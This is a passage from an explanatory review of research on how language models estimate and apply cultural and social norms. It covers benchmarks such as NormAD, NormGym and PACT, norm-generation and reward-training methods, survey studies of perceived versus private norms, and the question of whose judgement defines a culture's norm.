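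A model might still learn the right injunctive norm from those 30 accounts, because many of the guests would be complaining. Reporting bias is a bigger problem when nobody writes about a behaviour. A country's newspapers and novels may often mention disapproval of kissing in public, but their writers have little reason to discuss whether people may talk on a bus. Eriksson and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the models' better results on vulgar behaviour, but they call it provisional.

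Fiction adds another bias because plots usually depend on conflict. Liu and colleagues accept that films may show more unusual events than occur in ordinary life. One rule they showed Iranian raters was "It is admirable to face criminals alone", which seems to fit film heroes better than ordinary Iranians.

A model could also mistake what is common for what people approve of. The two often go together in everyday life. In the 2025 survey by Eriksson and colleagues, people tended to rate the scenarios they considered more common as more appropriate, with a correlation of 0.84. Either could cause the other, since norms affect what people do and people may come to accept what they often see. But the survey measured how common people think an action is in life, which can differ from how often it appears in text, as the dinner example shows.

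Old text is another possible source of error. The survey repeated 120 scenarios that other researchers had used in 26 of the same societies about 20 years earlier. Crying, for instance, had become more acceptable and flirting less so. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate ratings for both periods. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified the direction of change in 65% of cases, and the other three models did so in 46% to 52%. Guessing "more acceptable" every time would have been right in 56%. Models that can't tell the two periods apart may also be mixing them when they describe the present.

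None of these studies examined the models' training text, so they show where the estimates go wrong but not why. Eriksson and colleagues leave three explanations open. The models may have learned little about particular societies, the prompts may fail to draw out what the models have learned, or the models may have learned which societies are stricter but be bad at turning that into numbers.

Prompting in local languages improved the results, which suggests that English prompts miss some knowledge. Poor handling of numbers probably isn't the whole explanation, because the models' ratings within each society varied more than people's did. Changing the scale to 0–100 didn't solve the problem.

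Researchers could test reporting bias more directly using a model whose training text is public. They would count how often that text discusses each behaviour in each society, then check whether the model's estimates are better where there is more discussion. If they are not, reporting bias would be a weak explanation.

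## Getting norms into a model's answers

A developer who wants a model to follow a norm can state it in the prompt, for example "In Iran, a guest first declines more food and then accepts." The developer can instead fine-tune the model on sample answers that follow the norm. In experiments that compare the two methods, stating norms usually changes answers more. The advantage is large on one test and small or absent on others, and it depends on whether the stated norm fits the situation.

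### A country, a value or the exact rule

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024), an early test now mainly of historical interest, shows how much models gain from being given the relevant rule. It used GPT-4 to turn etiquette advice from the website Cultural Atlas into 2,633 short stories covering 75 countries. In one story, Michael eats at a friend's house and finishes everything on his plate to show he enjoyed the meal. The model had to say whether this was acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or, if the story neither followed nor broke the norm, "neutral". The stories didn't name a country, so models relied on one of three kinds of context.

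| Context | In Michael's story | Accuracy of the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Egypt | 51–55% |
| Value | Respect for the host's effort in preparing the meal | About 60% |
| Rule of thumb | Leave a little food to show abundance and appreciation | 81.8% (Mistral 7B), 87.6% (GPT-4) |

The correct answer is "no". The value doesn't determine the answer, because a guest who respected the cook's effort might well clear the plate. Guessing would be right about a third of the time, and two graduate students who had the rule reached 95.6% accuracy. GPT-4's score may be inflated because GPT-4 wrote the stories.

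Once a model has the rule, the task is close to reading comprehension. The rise in accuracy therefore shows that these models could apply many norms they couldn't work out from a country's name. They were much worse at identifying stories where the norm was irrelevant. On these neutral stories, five of the best models averaged 42% even with the rule, while the students scored 98%. In one example, the rule is about complimenting food, and the story is about someone who shares lunch with an unexpected visitor.

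### One model states the norm, another answers

Users seldom supply the relevant norm themselves. NormCraft, the November 2026 method behind the sunscreen example, has one language model infer the norms and another write the answer:

norms = *G*(request)

answer = *R*(request, norms)

*G* is the norm generator, which writes up to three norms, and *R* is the responder. Zhang and colleagues trained only *G* and left *R*'s parameters unchanged, so one generator can serve many responders. In their main experiment, both were open models from the Qwen3.5 family, *G* with 9 billion parameters and *R* with 4 billion.

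The researchers built the training data from 610 norms for 124 countries and regions, taken from a collection called PACT. For 340 of the norms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three kinds of scenario: one set before the act, one where someone follows the norm, and one where someone breaks it. The other 270 norms had only a scenario where someone breaks the norm. The first scenario below comes from the training data, and the other two are invented to match.

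| Stage | Scenario | What the generator should state |
|---|---|---|
| Before | A host in Iran offers a guest more food, and the guest hasn't replied | A guest first declines politely, then accepts |
| Following | The guest declines, then accepts when the host asks again | The same norm |
| Breaking | The guest accepts at once | The same norm, usually with how the guest's reply departs from it |

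The norm stays the same while the behaviour changes, so the generator can't succeed by treating whatever the guest does as the custom. But Claude models also checked the scenarios, so a mistaken cultural assumption could have passed every stage.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with imitation, in which they fine-tuned the responder on sample answers to the same scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the norm and wrote a suitable answer, and the responder learned to produce that answer from the scenario alone.

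### Coverage and Faithfulness

The main test used 483 questions from SafeWorld, a benchmark that supplies a reference norm for each question. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, listed the claims about norms in each reply and marked those that matched the reference. If reply *i* makes *nᵢ* such claims and *mᵢ* of them match, the scores over *N* replies are:

Coverage = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*mᵢ* > 0]

Faithfulness = (1/*N*) Σ *mᵢ* ÷ max(*nᵢ*, 1)

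The term 1[*mᵢ* > 0] equals 1 if at least one claim matches and 0 otherwise. In this invented example, the reference norm is to decline first and then accept.

| Reply | Claims (*n*) | Matches (*m*) | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the norm and three others | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| States the norm in two ways | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| States three other norms | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| States no norms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
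| Average | | | 50% | 31% |

Listing many norms to raise the chance of matching the reference lowers a reply's faithfulness score. But a claim that doesn't match may still be true, and neither score measures whether people in the culture would approve of the advice.

The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter responder. The CultureBank questions come from the collection of culture-shock comments.

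| Method | SafeWorld Coverage | SafeWorld Faithfulness | CultureBank Coverage | CultureBank Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 52.4% | 31.7% | 81.3% | 17.2% |
| Fine-tuning on sample answers | 58.8% | 39.1% | 78.7% | 34.9% |
| Norms found by keyword search | 50.9% | 30.8% | 45.3% | 13.5% |
| Untrained generator | 72.7% | 43.4% | 67.7% | 18.6% |
| Untrained generator, given examples | 74.1% | 49.3% | 74.9% | 23.7% |
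| Trained generator | 76.8% | 53.2% | 81.6% | 28.1% |

On SafeWorld, the trained generator raised Coverage by 24.4 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 6.4. On CultureBank, the trained generator hardly changed Coverage, and imitation scored higher on Faithfulness. The keyword search, which gave the responder the three closest norms from the training data, made answers slightly worse on SafeWorld and much worse on CultureBank. A stated norm apparently helps little if it concerns a different situation.

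An untrained generator raised Coverage on SafeWorld by 20.3 points, which was most of the improvement. Most of the improvement didn't require a larger model either. Coverage reached 75.4% when an untrained copy of the 4-billion-parameter model wrote norms for itself, but only 57.6% when the same model first wrote out general reasoning about the question.

However, the comparison with direct answers and imitation isn't entirely fair. For 407 of the 483 questions, the generator was asked which norm the described behaviour violated, but the responder received no such hint when it worked alone. Some of the improvement may come from being told that a norm was violated, which a user's question about sunscreen might not reveal. Giving every method the same hint would show whether it does.

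Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained generator with 14 responders. Coverage on SafeWorld rose for all of them, but within the Qwen family the increase shrank from 36.4 points for the smallest model to 13.5 for the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. That model's accuracy on multiple-choice social studies questions fell slightly, from 99.3% to 98.9%. None of the responders was a leading commercial model, and the trend suggests such models would gain less.

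### What the human check found

Two people scored replies to 50 of the SafeWorld scenarios without knowing which method had produced each reply. The table gives their average scores.

| Method | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 51% | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning on sample answers | 55% | 36.5% |
| Untrained generator, given examples | 75% | 47.6% |
| Trained generator | 73% | 45.8% |

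The trained generator's Coverage was 22 points higher than that of direct answers (95% confidence interval 9 to 35) and 18 points higher than that of imitation (7 to 30). These results support stating norms, though the same concern about the hint applies.

An untrained generator with three examples in its prompt did slightly better than the trained one, so this comparison doesn't support training the generator. The difference in Coverage is uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from 14 points in favour of the untrained generator to 10 points in favour of the trained one. The trained generator led on the full set of questions, but only by 2.7 points and only according to the judge model. A developer could reasonably start with a good prompt and train a generator only if the prompt proved inadequate.

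### Norms mined from surveys

NormCraft starts from norms that someone has already written. Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, had models write their own from the World Values Survey, using a method called CNCA. They compared three sources of information:

- The topic alone, such as religious values in the United States.
- The topic, five survey questions and the most common answer to each.
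- The topic, the same questions and all the answers in order of popularity.

The model wrote a statement for each survey question and then a general summary. Many of these statements aren't social norms. For example, one is that most Americans believe in life after death, which isn't a rule about how to behave.

The researchers then gave the statements to a model playing someone from the country and asked it other questions from the survey. If *aᵢ* is the number of the country's most common answer to question *i* and *rᵢ* is the model's, the score is:

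score = 100 × (1 − √[Σ(*aᵢ* − *rᵢ*)²] ÷ largest possible distance)

Suppose two questions each have options from 1 to 4. The country's most common answers are 1 and 1, and the model picks 2 and 3. The distance is √(1 + 4) = 2.24, the largest possible distance is √(9 + 9) = 4.24, and the score is 47.

The table gives average scores for 18 countries. The models are small reasoning models from early 2025.

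| Method | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 61.22 | 64.13 | 65.55 |
| Sample survey answers in the prompt | 60.38 | 62.05 | 67.21 |
| Norms from the topic alone | 61.19 | 64.77 | 66.40 |
| Norms from the most common answers | 61.66 | 65.80 | 68.24 |
| Norms from ranked answers | 61.11 | 64.12 | 65.94 |
| Fine-tuning on survey answers | 61.87 | 64.91 | 65.99 |

The second and fourth rows are worth comparing because both methods use the same kind of survey data. Turning the answers into statements scored 1.0 to 3.8 points higher than showing them as examples. But the improvement over no help was at most 2.7 points, and fine-tuning did better for the smallest model. Ranked answers worked less well despite containing more information, probably because the score depends only on the most common answer.

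Wang and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model to bring up relevant norms in its own reasoning. It scored 66.90, which beat ordinary fine-tuning but did not beat putting norms in the prompt. All these scores measure how well a model predicts survey answers, so they are weak evidence about the advice a model gives.

### Rewarding answers that follow a norm

In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) use norms to grade a model's answers during training instead of stating them in the prompt or supplying sample answers. They chose 62 World Values Survey questions on which countries differ, grouped them into eight topics, and turned each country's most common answers into statements. For Turkey, one such statement is that work should always come first.

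During training, the model answers a question several times. GPT-4o-mini compares each answer with the country's statements on the nearest topic. It gives 1 to an answer that supports at least one statement, −1 to an answer that contradicts any and 0 to an answer that is evasive or irrelevant. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage over the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

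For example, four answers with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and −1 have advantages of 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. The evasive answer becomes less likely even though it contradicts nothing.

The researchers compared this with fine-tuning the same small model, Qwen2.5 3B, on sample answers. They scored how closely the model's spread of survey answers matched each country's, with 100 being a perfect match. The original model averaged 72.5 across nine countries.

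| Training | One country per model | One model for all nine |
|---|---|---|
| Sample answers | 75.9 | 79.5 |
| Rewards for following norms | 79.5 | 82.8 |

Rewards worked better, but the norms and this test both came from the survey. GPT-4o was also given the survey statements when it compared open-ended answers. The marking is imperfect, since GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 81% of 101 examples, all about China.

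One risk of Zhao and colleagues' method is that it encourages firm answers even where a general value doesn't settle the case, since hedging gets no reward. In one example, the question was whether someone who has cut off their family completely should still pay for a relative's care or funeral. The model trained on sample answers for Iraq described the issue as complex and listed considerations, while the one trained with rewards answered yes and cited Iraqi family values. The related survey statement is that adult children have a duty to care for their parents, and it doesn't mention estrangement.

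### Why survey training can blur cultures

On average, Zhao and colleagues' models matched a country better when trained on all nine countries together, although the reward-trained model for Iraq did better when trained on Iraq alone. The average gain could come from having more data, but it also suggests that some of what the models learned wasn't specific to any country.

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tested for this directly. They trained a separate adapter, a small set of added parameters, on survey data for each of ten cultures. They then used every adapter to detect offensive language in every culture's test data. If the adapters had learned distinct cultures, the Korean one should do best on Korean data. With *Mᵢⱼ* as the score of adapter *i* on culture *j*, the measure of distinctiveness is:

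*D* = (1/*n*) Σ *Mᵢᵢ* ÷ (highest score of any adapter on culture *i*)

Suppose there are two cultures, Korean and Greek. On Korean data, the Korean adapter scores 36 and the Greek adapter scores 45. On Greek data, both score 40. *D* is then (36/45 + 40/40) ÷ 2 = 0.9.

The researchers also trained adapters on the survey data together with the NormAd stories, with these results:

| Model | *D*, survey only | *D*, survey and stories | F1, survey only | F1, survey and stories |
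|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.89 | 29.6 | 40.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 39.2 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 48.1 | 47.7 |

When trained on survey data alone, Llama's adapter for a culture often did worse on that culture than an adapter for a different one. Adilazuarda and colleagues found that survey answers from many cultures overlap heavily. The answers also contain little information about behaviour. For example, how important people consider family doesn't indicate which remark about someone's mother would cause offence. The stories describe particular acts in particular settings, which may be why they helped Llama so much. They made little difference for the other two models.

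The measure is flawed because ten identical adapters would score a perfect 1. Llama's 0.76 is therefore reasonable evidence of blurring, but Qwen's 0.94 doesn't show that its adapters learned distinct cultures. Survey training also cut Llama's share of invalid answers from 21.2% to 10.8%, so some improvements after it may reflect better instruction-following.

### Learning from other people's reactions

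Nobody has surveyed or written down the norms of most families, offices and clubs, so newcomers have to learn them on the spot. In *Reading the Room* (October 2026), Wynn and colleagues argue that models also need to be able to work out, from interaction alone, which behaviour a group enforces. They call this ability normative competence.

In their theory, a norm is a group's shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, which members enforce by punishing breaches. Such classifications cover almost everything people do, and they can change quickly. Many are "silly rules", such as dress codes and greeting rituals, which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Because punishment can sustain almost any rule, a model can't deduce a silly rule from its benefits or from a value such as respect.

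On this account, people's reactions provide information that their behaviour alone doesn't. A visitor who sees every host serve samosas learns what hosts do. If guests complain when a host serves none, the visitor also learns that guests expect samosas. In Bicchieri's terms, the first observation supports an empirical expectation and the second a normative one.

Children also copy pointless actions, often because they take them for norms, but experiments have found that they copy less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The models in Wynn and colleagues' study were not selective in this way. When a word limit made copying a disadvantage, the best editing model, Gemma 4 31B, saw its success at both following the norm and answering the exam questions fall by more than half.

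### NormGym

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can learn from punishments they can see. A newcomer enters a simple grid world, such as a café, with six to ten characters in all. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community enforces one of 50 hidden, arbitrary norms, such as avoiding a certain door, pausing between moves or queuing in a zigzag. Characters can break the norm, but a red X then appears on the offender for everyone to see.

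The newcomer spends 200 steps in the community and keeps a written guess at the norm. The researchers then freeze the guess and test the newcomer in new situations, where the shortest route always breaks the norm. An attempt counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without ever breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Joint success, familiar layout | Joint success, new layout | Goals reached, familiar layout |
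|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm more than doubled its joint success, so it had more trouble finding the norm than obeying it. People reached 88%, but this figure uses the best performance for each of 25 norms and is a poor guide to how an average person would do.

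The models' guesses about the norm improved most after the models broke it themselves, less after another character broke it, and hardly at all after others behaved acceptably. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol's guess was that characters had to keep their distance from members of other groups. That guess stayed the same through 173 unpunished moves that contradicted it, and changed only when the model's own move received a red X. By contrast, most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or on a mixture of that and their own moves.

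The set-up may have contributed to this weakness. The models kept a permanent record of every breach they saw, but otherwise had access to only the last ten steps. They would have lost access to most of the 173 acceptable moves, although they could have noted them in their written guess.

Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol was merely copying. They took eight norms it had followed perfectly and gave all the other characters an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it still succeeded every time on six of the eight. This looks better than the indiscriminate copying that Wynn and colleagues found, but Li and colleagues' test gave clearer feedback. A red X showed exactly who broke the norm and when, whereas Wynn and colleagues' newcomer received only the reply "No response."

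Training hasn't yet closed the gap. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL 4B, to choose acceptable actions and to judge those of others. Its joint success on unfamiliar norms of the same type rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching other characters. A larger model might benefit more. Real communities would be harder to learn from, because people who are offended may not show it.

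## Whose judgement counts as a culture's norm

Somebody has to decide what a norm is before developers can put it into a model's answers. Even a statement that looks like a plain fact about a country, such as "In Iran, a guest first declines more food", depends on whom researchers asked, whether those people gave their own view or guessed at other people's, and how the researchers combined the answers. Because of these choices, the same group of people can support opposite advice.

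### Ten people, three instructions

Suppose researchers ask ten people in one city about a host whose guest declines more food. They first ask whether the host should offer again, then whether most people in the city would expect the host to.

| Age | People | Think the host should offer again | Think most people expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 40 and over | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 10 | 4 | 8 |

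Six of the ten think the host should accept the refusal, so a developer who follows the majority's own view would have the model give that answer. Eight think most people expect a second offer, so a developer who follows the perceived norm would have the model answer that the host should offer again. A developer who keeps the full distribution would have it explain that people disagree and that older guests are more likely to want a second offer. If the researchers had recruited only people over 40, the majority's own view would also have been that the host should offer again, by three to one.

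The most useful answer depends on the host's aim. A host who wants to please this guest needs to know what people like the guest actually think. A host who worries about gossip needs to know the perceived norm, because neighbours who don't care may still assume everyone else does. In Bicchieri's terms, the second question measures normative expectations, which can keep a norm going after most people have stopped supporting it.

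A model can use the distribution either to describe the split or to give answers in proportion, telling four hosts in ten to offer again. Proportional answers would score well on a test that compares a model's answers with a survey, but each host would get one answer more or less at random and would not learn that people disagree.

### Asking people for both answers

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compares these choices using a new dataset, Re3Culture, which has more than 700 participants, with at least 150 each from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The researchers checked each person's tie to the culture using indicators including nationality, length of residence, main language and the culture the person identified with. They recruited people of different ages and genders, and from different regions or, in Singapore, different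 ethnic groups. Participants needed some familiarity with language models, which probably left out some older and poorer people.

Participants filled in two standard questionnaires about values. They also wrote over 20,000 principles about how people in their culture should behave, such as caring for one's parents. Finally, they chose realistic questions, ranked the values that mattered to each and wrote an answer. They reported their own views separately from what they believed their community expected, "even when you personally disagree".

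The main comparison uses one of the questionnaires, which covers ten values such as security, tradition and self-direction. Each person's score for a value is adjusted by subtracting that person's average over all ten, so the result shows priorities and not a habit of agreeing with everything. If *gⱼ* and *hⱼ* are two groups' average adjusted scores for value *j*, the distance between the groups is:

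distance = (1/10) Σ |*gⱼ* − *hⱼ*|

If one group scored 0.6, −0.2 and −0.4 on three values and another scored 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, they would differ by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the distance between them would be the average of those differences, 0.27.

People's own values were similar to the values they attributed to their community, but not the same. Yao and colleagues suggest that these perceived community values overrepresent highly visible norms, may repeat stereotypes and can lag behind change. People's answers about their own values have a different weakness, since they mix shared values with individual taste.

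Participants from another country were a poor substitute for a community's own members. Their values were further from those of the full community sample than the values of even small random subsets of that sample. This comparison favours the subsets, because their members are also in the full sample. A fresh sample from the same country would have been a fairer baseline.

Groups within a country differed almost as much as countries did. Yao and colleagues write that differences within a culture "approach or exceed" those between cultures, and give the figures 0.306 and 0.354. Judging by the order of their sentence, 0.306 is the distance between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 is the distance between cultures. The first is 86% of the second, which supports "approach" but not "exceed", although particular groups may differ from each other more than two countries do.

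Two features of the study probably narrow the gap between the figures. Small groups have noisier averages, which makes the groups look further apart than they are. The four countries are also all in Asia, and three share a Confucian heritage, so a more varied set of countries might have produced a larger distance between cultures.

The questionnaires were also weak predictors of how people ranked values in particular situations. A person's scores correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaged over the four cultures, conformity ranked above self-direction on questions about law and rights, and well below it on questions about personal life choices.

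Asking people which chatbot answer they prefer doesn't solve the problem. Yao and colleagues examined feedback on conversations about values or controversial topics in PRISM, an earlier dataset in which people chose between models' replies. People gave agreement with the reply's values as a reason in only 11.4% of the feedback, and mentioned helpfulness in 55.7%.

### Simulated respondents

Recruiting hundreds of people is expensive, so developers sometimes ask a language model to play members of a culture. Yao and colleagues tested this with general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, models built for particular regions, and models fine-tuned on cultural data. Telling a model to play someone from the culture brought its questionnaire answers closer to people's, but answers from random subsets of real participants were still closer. Role-playing did not consistently help on the open-ended questions.

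The simulated people varied less than real ones, perhaps partly because each gave only one answer, at a setting that makes output less random. They were closer to adults under 45 than to older adults, and in Singapore they were closer to Chinese, Indian and Malay participants than to smaller groups such as Eurasians. The smallest groups' averages are also the noisiest, which would make any model look further from them.

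In nearly every culture, the simulations were closer to the values people perceived in their community than to the values they held themselves. One explanation is that models learn from what people say publicly about their culture. A simpler one is that some prompts asked for values "widely shared" in the country, which is close to the question participants answered about their community.

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that models' answers were also closest to those of younger people in the United States. For each of 400 rules in Social Chemistry 101, 50 workers had guessed how many people would agree with it. The researchers asked eleven models the same question and compared each model's answers with the most common answer in each demographic group. Nine models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two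 to people in their thirties. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, but three were closest to those earning under $30,000. The closest group was not necessarily a good match, and all eleven models are now old.

The workers' guesses also show that people may not perceive the same norm. Their agreement with one another was −0.032, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The models agreed slightly more, at 0.109 to 0.155 depending on the prompt. Galarnyk and colleagues acknowledge that using each group's most common answer hides this kind of variation.

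### When most people misjudge their neighbours

Perceived norms can be wrong about matters that affect people's lives. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, anonymously surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, and 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men attended in groups of 30 from the same area, and on average each knew about half of the others. When offered a reward for accuracy, about three-quarters underestimated how many in their group had agreed.

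The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching app. Among men who had not heard the figure, 23% chose the app, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among those who had. Three to five months later, 6% of the wives of men who had not heard the figure had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 16% of the wives of men who had. The study was too small to show whether more of the latter wives found work.

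Since most of the men already supported women working, the most likely explanation is that the information changed what they thought other men would accept. A belief about a norm can therefore affect behaviour even when the belief is mistaken, as Bicchieri's account predicts.

A national online survey of about 1,500 young married men produced a similar result. Of these men, 82% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, and 92% underestimated how many others agreed. To check whether the men were giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, Bursztyn and colleagues had half of them report only how many statements in a list they supported. Comparing lists with and without the statement about women's work gave an estimate of 80% support, so pressure to give an acceptable answer probably didn't explain the result.

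*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. The survey largely repeated the finding, but the pattern differed markedly for three questions about how women's work affects the family. Support for a general right to work may not extend to its consequences at home, so the wording of the question matters.

A man could underestimate support and still know that most men agreed, as he would if he guessed 70%. The survey question is also about whether women should be *allowed* to work, which a man could support while preferring that his own wife stay at home. In a national survey in early 2018, only 4% of the men had a wife who worked outside the home. A model could therefore learn from what people do that Saudi wives stay at home, and from what Saudi men say in private that they support women working.

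### What this means for public text

Many of the men Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and those men misjudged others' views far more than men who discussed it often. If people are just as reluctant to write about a subject, their silence adds to the reporting bias in the public text from which norms are extracted.

Suppose 870 of 1,000 men support women working and 130 oppose it. If supporters expect disapproval, perhaps only 2% of them post about it, compared with 20% of opponents. That would give about 17 posts in favour and 26 against. A tool that counted posts would report a norm against women working, even if it classified every post correctly and every author was sincere. Collecting more posts of the same kind would not correct the error.

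A model that repeated this norm to users would also strengthen the mistaken belief, the reverse of what the researchers did in Riyadh. But public text can be as honest as private answers. Anonymous forums may reveal views that people would hide from their neighbours, and newspapers sometimes report surveys. Researchers could test a source by comparing the norms extracted from it with people's private views and with their guesses about others' views. If the norms matched the guesses better, the source would reflect what people think others believe more than what they believe themselves.

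### When the user disagrees with the norm

Even an accurate norm may not match what a particular person wants. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) studies this conflict using PACT, the June 2026 collection from which NormCraft's developers took their norms. Each item involves an actor, who must decide what to do, and a receiver, whose country sets the local norm. In one example from the paper, a guest in Japan would rather keep their shoes on in the host's home. The personal details in this table are invented.

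| Part of the item | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | A young woman from Brazil |
| Receiver | An older man from Japan |
| Situation | The actor arrives at the receiver's home |
| Cultural norm | Take off your shoes |
| Personal preference | Keep your shoes on |
| Who prefers what | The actor wants to keep her shoes on, and the receiver favours the norm |
| Choice | Follow the culture or allow the preference |

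Other versions of an item reverse the two people's wishes or have both of them favour the personal preference. Varying the people as well produced 318,720 items, based on the NormAd stories and statements from CultureAtlas. GPT-4o wrote the preferences, so they are plausible wishes rather than ones real guests expressed.

The choice of model mattered most. Mistral 7B allowed the preference 0.8% of the time on the CultureAtlas items, while Llama 3.1 8B allowed it 34.2% of the time. Borah and colleagues report that country shifted the models' choices by 7.8 percentage points, age by 1.0 and gender by 0.7. Models allowed preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings, and slightly more often for younger people and women.

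The figure for country isn't directly comparable with those for age and gender, because there are many countries but only two ages and two genders, and because changing the receiver's country also changes the norm. A rule about tipping in the United States may be easier to set aside than a rule about covering one's hair in Afghanistan. Varying the actor's country is a cleaner test because the norm can stay the same. Models allowed the preference between 12.2% and 16.7% of the time depending on how far apart the two countries were, and least often when both people came from the same country.

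A model can also make odd decisions even when the average effect is small. In one item, set in Iran, the actor would rather decline a second serving. A model accepted this when the receiver was an older woman, but when the receiver was an older man, it reasoned that older Iranian men should follow the custom. This is a hand-picked example, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

Some of the models' choices also depended on the order of the options. When Borah and colleagues asked OLMo 2 7B what it would personally do, it chose the norm 42% of the time when that option came first and 88% when it came second. The main test randomised the order, which keeps this effect from favouring one option overall but doesn't make the individual choices more meaningful.

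### What people in five countries chose

Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about 63 of the scenarios, and collected 4,098 usable judgements. Participants said what they would do in the actor's place and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The table gives the percentage of answers that allowed the personal preference.

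| Participants' country | Own choice | What most people would consider appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% |

Most answers to both questions followed the norm in every country, so majority votes over all the scenarios would hide the differences between countries that appear in the percentages. Brazilians were more willing to follow their own preference than they thought others would approve of, while South Africans were less willing. With so few people per country, the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

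Participants agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues interpret this to mean that people see more room for exceptions in a culture they know well. The instructions may have contributed, because they identified the option that followed the local expectation. Participants could draw on experience when judging their own country but had little besides the instructions to rely on when judging an unfamiliar one.

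The researchers then checked whether models could tell which scenarios divide people. If *hᵢ* is the share of people who follow the norm in scenario *i*, their level of agreement is:

agreement = max(*hᵢ*, 1 − *hᵢ*)

A 70–30 split gives 0.7 whichever option is ahead. The researchers calculated the same measure for each model by having it answer repeatedly as people of different countries, ages and genders. If a model chose the norm in 19 of 20 answers, its agreement would be 0.95. They then correlated the two sets of scores across scenarios.

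GPT-5.4-mini had the highest correlation, 0.24, so differences in its agreement accounted for only about 6% of the variation in people's agreement. It was also the best at choosing the option that most people chose, so matching the majority is a poor sign that a model can predict where people disagree.

All the models in this test were small, and larger ones may do better. The human percentages are uncertain, which limits how high any correlation could go. Comparing two random halves of the participants would give a benchmark for a good score. The measure also captures only whether a model changes its answer when it plays a different person, and a model could recognise that people are divided but still give the same answer each time.

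### Nationality as a stand-in for culture

Most research on cultural alignment uses countries to represent cultures. Borah and colleagues call this a coarse proxy because a country can contain many languages, ethnic groups and regions, and they note that PACT also leaves out religion, class and caste. A guest's age or religion could matter more than their nationality when a host decides whether to offer food again. The distances in Re3Culture support this criticism, since people of different ages, regions and ethnic groups differed almost as much as people of different countries.

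The practical case for using countries is still strong. Surveys usually sample people by country, and a user's country is often the only relevant information a model has about them. People in a country also tend to share schools, laws and media, and the 90-society survey found real differences in everyday norms. Finer categories soon leave too few people in each group. Dividing 150 participants by three age groups, two genders and five regions, for example, would leave an average of five per group.

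More detailed descriptions of users don't reliably improve a model's answers either. When Borah and colleagues told models to play someone of the participants' country, age and gender, OLMo's average error in predicting how often people follow the norm fell from 0.278 to 0.217, but DeepSeek's rose from 0.092 to 0.128.

Yao and colleagues recommend treating information about a community as a starting estimate to revise as better evidence arrives. Statisticians have a standard way to do this, which combines a small group's answers with those of the whole country:

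estimate = (*n* × group share + *k* × country share) ÷ (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of people in the group who answered, and *k* sets how much weight the country's figure gets. Suppose 60% of people in a country want a second offer of food, but only two of the eight respondents from one city do. If *k* is 12, the estimate for the city is (8 × 0.25 + 12 × 0.60) ÷ 20, or 46%. With 80 respondents from the city and the same 25% wanting a second offer, the estimate would be 30%. *k* should be smaller where groups within the country differ a lot, so researchers can set it properly only if they have recorded more about their respondents than nationality.

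## Which norms a model should follow, and who decides

A developer could estimate a city's norms perfectly and still not know what a model should do with them. The model could report that people in the city approve of something, advise someone who lives there, or follow the norm itself. These are different acts, and people who disagree about which norms a model should adopt often have different ones in mind.

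### Describing, advising and acting

Suppose a town has two norms. One is that a host should offer food again when a guest declines. The other, which restricts people's rights, is that a married woman should not take a job outside the home. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Offer food again | Wives should not take outside jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the norm | "Hosts here usually offer a second time." | "Many people here disapprove of wives who take outside jobs." |
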